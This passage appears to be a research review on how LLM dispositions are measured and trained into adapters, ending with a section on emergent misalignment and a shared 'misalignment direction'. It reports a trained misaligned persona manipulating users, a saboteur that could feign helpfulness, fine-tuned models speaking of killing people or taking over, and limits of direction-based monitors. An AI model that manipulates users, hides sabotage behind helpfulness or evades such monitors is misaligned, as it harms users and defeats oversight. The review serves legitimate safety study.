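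Even an unbiased questionnaire has to predict behaviour to be useful. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas on which a user wants advice, then compared what 25 models said about themselves with what they recommended. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Most of them recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. (They made the comparison only on dilemmas that divided human raters, so that an obviously right answer would not drive the result.)

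Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) therefore compared Big Five items with items about the exact behaviour being tested, such as how carefully the model intended to play a particular card game. The tests covered risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias in 11 models. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. The specific items did much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias, about as high as in people.

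That figure comes from conversations in which the model could see its own questionnaire answers while doing the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, 9 of the 11 models lost the positive correlation. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups but their behaviour did not, so answering the questionnaire seems to have influenced their behaviour in the task that followed. Prompting the models to adopt personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine.

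Questionnaires have other weaknesses that matter especially for adapted models. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that small changes in wording can shift a score substantially even when the model hasn't changed. Fine-tuning may reduce this sensitivity. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on essays whose writers had known Big Five profiles, and the models' questionnaire answers became more stable under rephrasing. But they concluded that the essays lacked the cues needed to express those profiles faithfully, so a stable score can still be wrong.

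Character training also often includes text in which the model describes itself. Maiya and colleagues wrote each persona as a list of first-person statements and had the models write biographies of themselves as further training data. A model trained this way has already practised giving answers much like those the questionnaire asks for. If it then claims to be deeply caring, this shows that it learned the training text, but we still have to measure how it treats users.

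### Putting the model in a scenario

Scenario tests present a situation that calls for a choice instead of asking direct questions such as "Are you cautious?" The best-known one for language models is TRAIT, introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). The paper uses a database of commonsense knowledge to expand two short human questionnaires, one for the Big Five and one for the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), into 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In each question, a user describes a realistic situation and wants advice, and the model picks from four options that reflect different levels of the trait. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of such tests, models refuse to answer far less often than on ordinary questionnaires.

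Researchers disagree about what TRAIT measures. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a measure of stable behavioural tendencies. The persona cartography project used it to measure "self-identification", and relied on judge models to score the trait in text the models wrote. Self-identification is the safer reading, at least for the standard version of TRAIT, which only compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and doesn't have it write any advice.

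For this reason, Zhang and colleagues changed the procedure so that the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. They also reported the share of usable replies alongside the trait score. That share matters when a researcher steers or heavily trains a model. If only 10 of 100 replies are coherent and 9 of those pick the high-trait option, the trait score is 90% even though the model has mostly stopped giving coherent replies.

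Taubenfeld and colleagues went further by not showing the model any options. Each of their 2,262 dilemmas has two opposing courses of action, but the model gives advice in its own words, and a judge model decides which action the advice matches. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told them to book it, while all ten human raters preferred to wait.

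The same study found that when human raters split evenly, a typical model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. This consistency makes adapters harder to compare. If the base model already recommends the cautious option in 19 of 20 attempts, a caution adapter can barely increase that rate, so a researcher would do better to choose dilemmas on which the base model's recommendations vary.

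The main weakness of scenario tests is that a model's answers may not match its actions. A model that gives careful financial advice may still be careless when it runs commands on someone's computer. Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the models to commit to one action, whereas an assistant without that instruction might hedge.

A test that records only the action can miss a disposition too. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about what a given character would do. In one, the character files the same complaint in all four options. In the first option the character also tries to recruit allies, in two others the character adds moralising or blame, and in the last the character acts alone and makes a brief, well-prepared complaint. Experts matched the last option to a reserved and fairly conscientious character. As with the steroid replies,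 the central decision is the same across the options, but the way the character carries it out differs.

### Letting another model judge

For free text, researchers usually give a judge model the reply and a description of the disposition, and ask it for a score. This method can cover any disposition that someone can describe, but the judge is also a trained model with its own dispositions.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores. Judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, and they were no better at recognising the author's character when the author belonged to their own family. So choosing a judge from a different family, a common precaution, would remove only a small part of the problem.

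The judge's character probably doesn't always add the same amount to every score, so subtracting one adapter's score from another's may not cancel it out. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared several biases in five judge models and found that style had by far the largest effect. The style effect ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings and bullet points over plain prose, while the effect of answer order was at most 0.04. Some judges preferred longer answers and one preferred shorter ones. An adapter that makes a model chatty will often change the formatting and length of its answers, and these changes could account for part of its "warmth" score.

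A judge's agreement with the content can also distort its scores. In *prior prejudice*, judges scored a bare assertion they had been trained to believe up to 3.4 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than an opposing claim with the same structure, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A judge that disapproves of manipulation might similarly underrate how skilfully a misaligned adapter manipulates.

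Repeating the measurement with the same judge won't reveal such biases. *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) had nine judges score 120 items three times each. Each judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between judges was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). That task involved rubrics for video material, and judges might agree more on whether a reply is sarcastic.

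How a researcher words the judge's task also affects its verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a reply that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. The judge found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when that rule was part of a long rulebook. Judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list, which suggests scoring one trait at a time.

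*EigenBench* (2025) deals with disagreement by having models judge one another against a written set of principles and giving some judges more weight than others. It assumes that a model whose own behaviour fits the principles better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour does. Garg's result gives some reason to doubt this, since giving more weight to judges of one character could also favour that character's tastes.

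Judges seem to work best when asked narrow questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their judge only which of two written actions a reply recommended, and its answers matched their own labels for all 100 replies in a sample. But even accurate scores don't show why a disposition appears to have changed. In the persona cartography project, when a user pushed back, a control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged raised Llama's rate of wrongly apologising almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. If the agreeableness adapter had been compared only with the base model, nearly all of its effect would have been mistaken for an effect of agreeableness.

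### Watching which trait the model chooses

Maiya and colleagues wanted to avoid self-reports, so they based their test on revealed preference, a method from economics for inferring what people want from what they choose.

1. They draw two traits at random from a list of about 150 single words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive".
2. A system prompt tells the model to adopt one of the two for the conversation and not to say which.
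3. The model answers an ordinary user request from a public collection of chats.
4. A judge model reads the answer and guesses which trait the model chose. That trait wins the round.
5. After 25,000 rounds, they convert the wins and losses into an Elo score for each trait.

Elo scores come from chess. On the usual scale, if traits A and B have scores R_A and R_B,

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

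A trait with 1,200 points should beat one with 1,000 points about 76% of the time. The 150 traits make 11,175 pairs, so each pair meets only about twice in 25,000 rounds. The method still suits this problem because each trait takes part in about 333 rounds, which is enough for a fairly stable score.

Running the test before and after training shows which traits strengthened and which weakened. Training on the loving persona, or on the "flourishing" persona of an assistant that puts humanity's long-term good first, weakened traits like arrogance. The flourishing model also became more ethical and less flattering, and the loving model became gentler and more contemplative. The misaligned model became more argumentative and less remorseful. The personas' descriptions focus on desired behaviour, so the fall in opposing traits suggests the models learned something broader than a list of instructions.

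Maiya and colleagues also compared how three base models ranked traits, using Spearman correlation, which depends only on order. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If two rankings of four traits differ only in that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.8. Before training, the average correlation between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B was 0.44. Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal traits, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. After the loving training, the correlation was 0.87 and the scores were more spread out, meaning the preferences had become stronger.

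This is good evidence that the training gave three different models a similar pattern of expressed traits, across far more traits than the training text described. It is much less clear whether the models now share values. Most of the words on the list describe manner. Choosing "supportive" over "pedantic" also doesn't require the model to give up anything, and we usually learn what someone values from what they will give up for it. A version of the test that offered a choice between pleasing the user and warning them would come closer to measuring values.

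The word "chooses" may also overstate what the model does, because the judge sees only the answer. If a model ignores the instruction and writes in its usual warm tone, the judge will still pick the warmer of the two words, and the test will count this as a preference. Maiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with three wordings of the instruction, asking the model to pick the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random. A model that followed the third instruction perfectly would show no preferences, so any preference measured under it is better described as a habit.

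The measurement is also partly circular, as they acknowledge. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that had played each persona to produce the training examples. All three students learned to imitate its portrayal of a loving assistant, and it then rated how loving they sounded. This may account for some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87, and ratings from humans or a second judge would show how much.

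### Values in real conversations

All of these measures use situations that researchers invented, and a model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Records of ordinary use largely avoid this problem.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) used 309,815 conversations, spread evenly over three models and twenty languages, in which users had given Claude a subjective task. Anthropic had earlier collected 3,307 values from Claude's conversations (reported by Huang and colleagues), and it merged these into 339. Claude then labelled each value as present or absent in each conversation. A statistical method grouped values that tended to occur together into four axes, such as warmth against rigour and deference against caution, while controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

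On the second of those axes, Opus 4.7 sat 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 sat 0.14 towards deference. These differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time. They match the models' reputations, since users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm. The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in the labels, so most of the differences between conversations lie outside them.

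Anthropic is careful to write of the values that Claude "expresses", and the labels include brevity and positive framing, which are closer to style. The expressed values also varied by language. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, so two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan in different languages could come away with different impressions of it. The same three models produced the conversations in every language, so such differences can appear without any difference in weights. When two adapters differ on a profile of expressed values, a researcher therefore needs to check that the difference holds across languages and kinds of request before treating it as a difference in character.

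## Training a chosen disposition into an adapter

Several of the adapted models discussed so far came from Open Character Training, a procedure that Maiya and colleagues released in November 2025. AI companies had been training character into their assistants for more than a year by then, but had not published full details. Open Character Training uses two rounds of training to turn a written description of a character into an adapter. People write the description and some of the prompts, and language models write all the replies the adapter is trained on.

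### From a description to preference pairs

Maiya and colleagues call the description a constitution, which consists of about ten handwritten first-person statements. In the nonchalant persona's constitution, the assistant says it adopts a laid-back tone, plays down the urgency of problems, admits uncertainty in a relaxed way and keeps its replies short. First-person statements like these can go straight into a prompt as a role for a model to play. Anthropic's 2023 constitution instead consisted of instructions for choosing the better of two responses.

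Training without a written target can still produce a persona that nobody chose. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, reinforcement learning discouraged two models from identifying themselves as language models without specifying who they should be instead. Most runs on Mistral 7B ended with the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of personas, mostly rural working-class Americans.

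The next step is to collect prompts for the character to react to. For each statement in the constitution, Maiya and colleagues wrote five prompts and had Llama 3.3 70B generate 45 similar ones, which makes about 500 per persona. In the prompts for the nonchalant persona, one user has sent their boss an embarrassing typo, and another is worried about climate change and wants to discuss it with their parents. The researchers also added general prompts from LIMA, a public dataset.

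A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then plays the character. Its system prompt contains a name, the constitution, a statement that these traits shape its goals and drives, and an instruction not to mention them. GLM reasons before it answers, so Maiya and colleagues also wrote the opening of its reasoning, in which it resolves to match its traits. They then deleted the system prompt and the reasoning, leaving the user's prompt and the finished reply, which is the chosen response. The student model answers the same prompt with no instructions, and its answer is the rejected response.

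The student therefore has to learn to do without instructions what the teacher did with them. It never receives the teacher's reasons. GLM's prompt contained many references to goals and values, but a teacher that wrote the same replies under very different instructions would have produced exactly the same adapter.

DPO with β = 0.1 trains a rank-64 adapter on these pairs. The adapter's α is 128, so the model adds twice the product BA. The loss also includes the imitation term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.1, and a per-token KL penalty. Each persona has about six million tokens of training data.

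In one published example of the nonchalant Llama, a user asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. Before training, Llama listed six considerations, including local noise rules and keeping a record of the barking. After DPO, it opened with "Oh man" and joked about the barking Olympics, but still told the user about noise rules, animal control and when the police might help.

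### Training the model on its own self-descriptions

In the second round, the student generates its own training data. Maiya and colleagues gave the DPO-trained model ten prompts asking it to describe itself, for example in a diary entry or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and sampled 1,000 responses to each. In a Wikipedia-style biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles.

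The paper calls this introspection, but the constitution's ten statements were still in the system prompt while the model wrote, so much of the biography paraphrases them. The researchers hoped the model would also add details about the character that the constitution left out.

The other 2,000 transcripts are ten-turn conversations in which the model talks to a copy of itself. After each turn, the software swaps the roles of user and assistant, so the model always writes as the assistant. Half the conversations begin with complete freedom and half with an invitation to reflect. The conversations vary much more than the self-descriptions, and in one of them two sarcastic copies discuss watching paint dry in great detail.

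Maiya and colleagues trained a second rank-64 adapter by supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts, about eight million tokens, with the same batch size and learning rate. They then merged the two adapters linearly and released one merged adapter per persona. Each released adapter therefore combines both stages, and a reader can't tell from it alone whether a feature comes from imitating GLM or from the self-descriptions.

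Commercial developers also train on text about a model's character. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic confirmed that it had used supervised training on a document that explains who Claude should be and why.

After the second round, the nonchalant Llama's answer about the dog was shorter and more relaxed. It guessed that the dog was bored, suggested a chat through the fence, and proposed enjoying the "free alarm system". It no longer mentioned noise rules or animal control. Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content. That is true of their steroid example, in which every persona refused, but in the dog example the user also gets less advice. This is consistent with the constitution, which tells the assistant to play down problems.

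A haiku shows more clearly what the second round can add. When asked for a haiku on no particular subject, the original Llama tended to write about winter and moonlight. After DPO, the humorous version still wrote about snowflakes. It changed the subject only after the second round, when it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

The second round can also make manipulation less subtle. After it, the misaligned Llama stayed in character but manipulated users more blatantly than after DPO alone, when it had often gone back to sounding like a helpful assistant. Maiya and colleagues note that those lapses could themselves be in character, since a saboteur might pretend to be helpful. They leave the question open, and a transcript alone can't settle it.

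### How well the character holds

In the persistence test described earlier, prompted models often fell back into the generic assistant when told to break character. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* suggests that in this kind of lapse the model does represent the requested personality, but often too weakly to overcome its default behaviour. An adapter might help by strengthening the character or by weakening the default, but the persistence test doesn't distinguish between the two.

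It also counts some reasonable behaviour as failure. One of the eight instructions asks for a neutral, natural tone, and another tells the model to try very hard to respond neutrally. A user might well want a neutral response, but a prompted model that complies scores worse than an adapted model that stays sarcastic. Some of the adapters' robustness may therefore come from making the model less able, or less willing, to follow instructions about style.

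The table gives the results of two further tests. The first is the continuation test from the previous section, now including scores after DPO alone. In the second, a judge model chose the more coherent reply in each pair, given the persona.

| Test of the fully trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised in the continuation (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
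| The same after DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| More coherent than the prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than the steered model | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than after DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the second round of training is worth doing. The coherence results are less certain. The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, the adapted models' teacher, so it may have favoured them, although Maiya and colleagues discarded any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the two replies. On Gemma, the adapted models' win rate against prompting is only about one standard error above an even split.

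The comparison with steering also depends on the steering strengths, which Maiya and colleagues tuned by hand. When asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced long strings of hyphenated capitals. A lower strength might have given a more coherent but less sarcastic reply.

They also ran three personas (flourishing, loving and misaligned) through five standard benchmarks and concluded that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support this. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors of only about 1.2 points. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about pronouns, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with those two personas and to 67.2% even with the misaligned one.

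The training procedure itself probably changed how Qwen handles these tests, whatever the persona, because it's hard to see why a loving character and a saboteur should both be better at resolving pronouns.

### Prompting, steering and adapters compared

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared the three approaches on the Big Five, using two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They also tested knowledge, performance as an agent and demographic bias, and looked at changes within each run. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, matched the target personality best but made the models worse at their tasks. Prompting also matched it well and barely reduced the models' abilities. Steering was competitive, and one can adjust it while the model is running. Openness was the hardest trait for every method, and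 they had to develop a technique to separate it from conscientiousness.

Handa and colleagues found a loss of ability, which conflicts with what Maiya and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and training data, and Handa and colleagues included agent tasks, which may be easier to disrupt than multiple-choice questions. I don't expect all personality adapters to affect ability equally, because they are trained in so many different ways.

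Steering can look better or worse depending on the measure. The steering method in *PERSONA* (2026) scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) used the same method as a baseline in conversations. They gave two copies of a model different random personalities, had them talk for ten turns, and asked raters which one showed more of a given trait, so guessing would be right half the time. The raters also scored how natural the conversation was from 1 to 5, and Cho and colleagues rescaled these scores to 0–100.

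| Method (Llama 3 8B) | Trait identified, people | Naturalness, people | Naturalness, judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 73.3% | 74.4 | 39.4 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| Trained vectors (PsychAdapter) | 71.2% | 53.6 | 14.7 |
| Generated low-rank adapter (DPG) | 69.9% | 66.2 | 33.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 43.0 |

FATE-5, Cho and colleagues' own method, learns a sequence of input vectors that encode the personality, then adds a LoRA adapter to make the conversation natural again. DPG uses a second network to generate an adapter from the five trait scores.

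Steering made the traits easy to identify, but both people and judge models found the conversation unnatural. People rated prompting the most natural of all the methods, while the judge models ranked FATE-5 above it, which is another reason to be careful with comparisons that rely on judge models alone. The differences in trait identification are small. People made 984 evaluations, roughly 200 per method, so a five-point gap could easily be chance.

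None of these baselines is an adapter for a single fixed character. The closest comparison for such an adapter is *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous conference submission. It tests the adapters Maiya and colleagues released for Qwen 2.5 7B against the original Qwen given each constitution as a system prompt. It uses other models to judge the replies to moral dilemmas and EigenBench to convert their judgments into Elo-style scores.

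Across eleven constitutions, training an adapter on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 points. On EigenBench's scale, that is about a two-and-a-half-fold increase in the judges' combined rating of the model. The gains ranged from 241 points for sycophancy to 15 for goodness. The gain for goodness was probably small because Qwen's developers had already trained the model to be good.

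Prompts worked well for the humorous, nonchalant, poetic and sarcastic characters but had much less effect for the loving and misaligned ones. With the mathematical constitution, the prompt lowered the score by 26 points, while the adapter raised it by 223. So a prompt may be an adequate substitute for an adapter when the disposition is mostly a way of speaking.

Training and prompting also had different side effects. The sarcasm adapter scored 140 points above the original model on the misalignment constitution, compared with 115 for the misalignment adapter. A sarcasm prompt had no such effect, apparently because the judges read the prompted replies as an obvious performance. An experiment that used a prompted character as an easier substitute for a trained one would not have revealed this side effect.

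When an adapter and a prompt conflict, the adapter usually matters more. The same paper combined three adapters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with prompts for the same three characters. Of the variation in scores explained by these two factors, the adapter accounted for 78.5% and the prompt for the rest. For scores on the misalignment constitution, though, the prompt accounted for 57.4%, and a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned adapter's bad behaviour.

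### Ten adapters for five traits

*Persona Cartography* (Baines et al., 2026) adapted Open Character Training to the Big Five, training one adapter to raise each trait and one to lower it. In each constitution, the assistant declares itself high (or low) on one trait and unchanged on the other four. More elaborate constitutions worked less well.

Baines and colleagues' main change was to have the teacher write the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. In the original recipe, GLM writes the chosen response and the student writes the rejected one, so the two differ in author as well as in character. If GLM tends to open more warmly than Llama, DPO will reward warm openings even for a persona that has nothing to do with warmth. When the teacher writes both, DPO doesn't reward habits that appear in both responses, much as a shared topic cancels out of a steering vector. They found that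 this reduced the overlap between traits and made the raising and lowering adapters move a trait in opposite directions more reliably. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher instead of GLM made almost no difference.

On Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, according to a judge model calibrated against human-validated ratings. Each also changed at least one other trait. The teacher model may associate one trait with another when it writes the training responses, and the five traits aren't fully independent in people either.

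They repeated the training on five more models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but tested these mostly with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test. As the previous section explained, TRAIT is closer to a self-description than to a record of behaviour, so most of the evidence about what the adapted models write comes from one model of modest size.

The effects also persisted when Baines and colleagues reduced the trained adapters from rank 64 to rank 1, which leaves one output direction per weight matrix. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that a constant shift produces most of a trait adapter's effect. But even a rank-1 adapter changes many matrices, each in its own direction, so the result doesn't mean that a single direction in the whole model represents agreeableness.

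Baines and colleagues also applied the adapters to mixtures of Llama's pretrained and instruction-tuned weights. The adapters still worked when the mixture was only a quarter of the way towards the instruction-tuned version, so they evidently don't need a fully instruction-tuned model.

They had more trouble with a model trained only on text written before 1930. The recipe failed completely at first because the model had no concept of an AI assistant. They rewrote the prompts in period language and changed the constitution to describe "a correspondent of the year 1928". Some adapters then worked, including the one for low conscientiousness, but others did not. The replies were also less coherent than those of modern models.

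Some of the adapters changed behaviour that matters for safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with harmful requests more often. The neuroticism adapters had a more predictable effect on Gemma 3 27B, which Soligo and colleagues had found to express frustration and even desperation when it can't solve a problem. In eight-turn conversations about impossible puzzles, the high-neuroticism adapter made these outbursts more common and the low-neuroticism one made them rarer.

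Baines and colleagues also tracked openness through conversations of fifteen turns. A system prompt lowered it at first, but it drifted back to its original level. With an adapter, it stayed low. Activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a chosen direction, was as stable as the adapter, but its replies were slightly less coherent. The experiment was small, with about twenty conversations per method, and the methods started from different levels of openness. Still, the result agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding that trained characters last longer than prompted ones.

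### The adapter that should have changed nothing

The most important result in *Persona Cartography* may be that its control adapter changed the models' behaviour. This adapter went through the whole procedure with a constitution that told the assistant not to vary on any of the five traits. If the procedure were neutral, the adapter would have left Llama and Gemma much as they were. Instead, it changed how frustrated Gemma became, and it raised Llama's rate of needless apologies almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

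A comparison with the untouched base model therefore measures two things at once:

adapted model − base model = effect of the procedure + effect of the trait

Suppose the base model apologises needlessly 20% of the time, the control adapter 40%, the high-agreeableness adapter 45% and the low-agreeableness adapter 35%. Compared with the base model, the high-agreeableness adapter seems to add 25 points, but 20 of them come from the training procedure. The comparison is more misleading for the low-agreeableness adapter, which seems to add 15 points. A researcher might conclude that lowering agreeableness makes a model apologise more, when it reduced needless apologies by 5 points relative to the control.

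A study without a control adapter can still separate the two if it has trained the trait in both directions:

effect of the trait = (high − low) / 2

effect of the procedure = (high + low) / 2 − base

With the same numbers, this gives 5 and 20 points. The same arithmetic separated a trait from a habit of agreeing on questionnaires, and it has a similar weakness here. It assumes that the two adapters are equally strong and that the effects add up. The second assumption may fail when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

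By this standard, the evidence for neuroticism is stronger than the evidence for apologies, because the two neuroticism adapters moved Gemma's frustration in opposite directions. A side effect common to both adapters could not have caused that.

Baines and colleagues don't know why the control adapter changed behaviour. Its constitution may be partly responsible, because requiring an assistant to be moderate in every respect also gives it a character. Or the cause may be elsewhere in the pipeline, perhaps in the teacher's style or in the thousands of transcripts in which the model talks about itself. A second control adapter, whose teacher answered without a constitution, would help distinguish these explanations.

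The same doubt applies to earlier work. None of the eleven personas in Open Character Training is neutral, so the shifts in Qwen's benchmark scores have no control to be compared with. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, every adapter except the one for goodness lowered Qwen's goodness score, even the loving one. This is one of the paper's more striking results, and it also lacks a control. The paper's explanation is that Qwen was already about as good as it could be, so almost any further training would make it worse. That may be right, but then the drop shows little about love, sarcasm or poetry in particular. The drop might also be a quirk of this training procedure. A control adapter would have shown how much of it occurs without any of those characters.

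Comparing two adapters directly, such as the loving one and the sarcastic one, removes the changes that the training procedure made to both. It doesn't show which of them changed from the base model, or whether both did, so it complements a control adapter but can't replace it.

Activations need the same correction. The activation difference between a high-agreeableness adapter and the base model includes any changes that the control adapter also makes. If researchers extract a direction from this difference and call it "agreeableness", it may partly reflect the general effect of character training, which would also appear in the disagreeable model.

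## When a trained disposition spreads beyond its training data

The sarcasm adapter raised Qwen's score on the misalignment constitution, although its trainers wanted only sarcasm. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can have a much larger side effect called emergent misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes talked about killing people or taking over, whereas a version trained on secure code did not.

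The model's rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate.

### Cleaner model organisms

Models trained on insecure code are awkward for studying the effect because they are sometimes incoherent and tend to write code unprompted. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained on advice instead. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and give each a subtly wrong answer for the harmful dataset and a correct one for the control.

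*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 14 billion parameters reached 40% misalignment while staying 99% coherent. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Some replies advised doctors to perform unnecessary surgery for the money, and others said that women should support men as leaders. A single rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix was enough to produce the effect.

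### Replications and failures

Other researchers have reproduced the result with advice data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned replies more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with under 5% before. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% of prompts outside their training topics, and those trained on financial advice did so for 35%.

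Training on insecure code has produced this spread much less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and counted an effect only if the insecure version scored significantly worse with both seeds. GPT-4o passed a similar comparison, but of the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B passed. Both are very large, and across all the models the effect tended to grow with size (a correlation of 0.67).

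Size can't be the whole explanation, since the advice data cause misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight models and thirteen datasets. The form of the training data seems to matter more. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

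Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that models learned most of the insecure-coding skill before they became detectably misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40. Stopping at the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment would have kept 93% of the skill on average. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. However, each misalignment check used 720 short completions, so a small shift could have begun earlier without reaching statistical significance.

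Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of this disagreement to the length of the evaluation prompts, because longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment.

### A direction that carries over between models

If a model misbehaves on many topics after training on one, the training may have changed something general. To look for this change, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice using only nine rank-1 adapters, each on a different one of its 48 layers. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time.

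The misalignment direction at each layer is a misaligned model's average activation on misaligned answers minus its average on aligned ones, the same calculation used for a steering vector.

One such direction came from a larger model organism, which had 336 rank-32 adapters trained on bad medical advice. Adding this direction to the original chat model at a single middle layer made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

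Another direction came from the nine-adapter model itself. Ablating it there reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 1%.

Ablating a direction from the nine-adapter medical model also reduced misalignment in other models. When Soligo and colleagues ablated it in a model trained on extreme-sports advice, which had 336 adapters of higher rank, misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Most of the sports model's misalignment therefore depended on a direction found in the medical model, even though the two models had different training data and very different adapters.

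Six of the nine adapters contributed to general misalignment, while two acted mainly on medical topics, so the training had also taught the model something specific to its data.

Li and colleagues tested whether the direction is as general as it looks. They extracted directions from models trained on different datasets and compared them:

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
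|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes, as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" are harmless opinions, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these opinions in chat form produced a direction closer to the one from medical advice in chat form than training on the same medical advice rewritten as code did. When Li and colleagues ablated the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice, misalignment rose. A monitor built around one misalignment direction might therefore work on every model trained on advice and fail on one trained on code.

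### How a cosine of 0.04 is possible

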